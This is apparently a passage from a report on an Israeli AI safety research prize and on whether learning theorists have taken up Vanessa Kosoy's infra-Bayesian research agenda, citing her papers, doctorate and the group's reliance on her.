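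In late 2025 ALTER, together with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence, announced an annual prize for AI safety research done in Israel. According to ALTER, Reuth Mirsky, Sarah Keren and Scott Aaronson would do the final review of the papers. The prize was much easier to enter than the $50,000 contest of 2022, because it was open to AI safety work in general and researchers did not need to learn Kosoy's theory first. By mid-2026 ALTER had chosen a winner and planned to announce the result at an Israeli AI conference.

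The new prize may draw Israeli academics into AI safety, but it is unlikely to help CORAL much. A winner could work on any part of the field, and ALTER and CORAL had largely separated by then.

### Whether academics have joined the agenda

Kosoy's doctorate and the three papers are the evidence that infra-Bayesian research has really entered learning theory. Two university groups have taken her on as a student, and reviewers at JMLR and COLT accepted all three papers within about a year. The LTFF had relied mainly on references when it funded her. Funders can now cite theorems that specialists have reviewed, although good theorems about bandits don't establish that the agenda will make AI safer.

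But almost all of this depends on Kosoy. She is an author of all four papers, although Appel presented at COLT. She is also the only member of the group with a known university post or place, so if she left the Technion, the group would have no known formal tie to a university. No established academic has co-written any of the papers, and on the present evidence, learning theorists have not yet taken up her agenda, although she has entered their field.

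Outside theorists have had little time to build on the group's recent papers. The JMLR paper appeared in July 2025 and the second COLT paper a year later, and a follow-up to either might take a year or more to write. The work is also easier to take up than it was during ALTER's contest, when most of it existed only as forum posts. For example, Kosoy and Pathak ask whether their fast method could extend to the reinforcement learning problems that Appel and Kosoy studied. A learning theorist could work on that question without reading the old posts or being interested in AI alignment.
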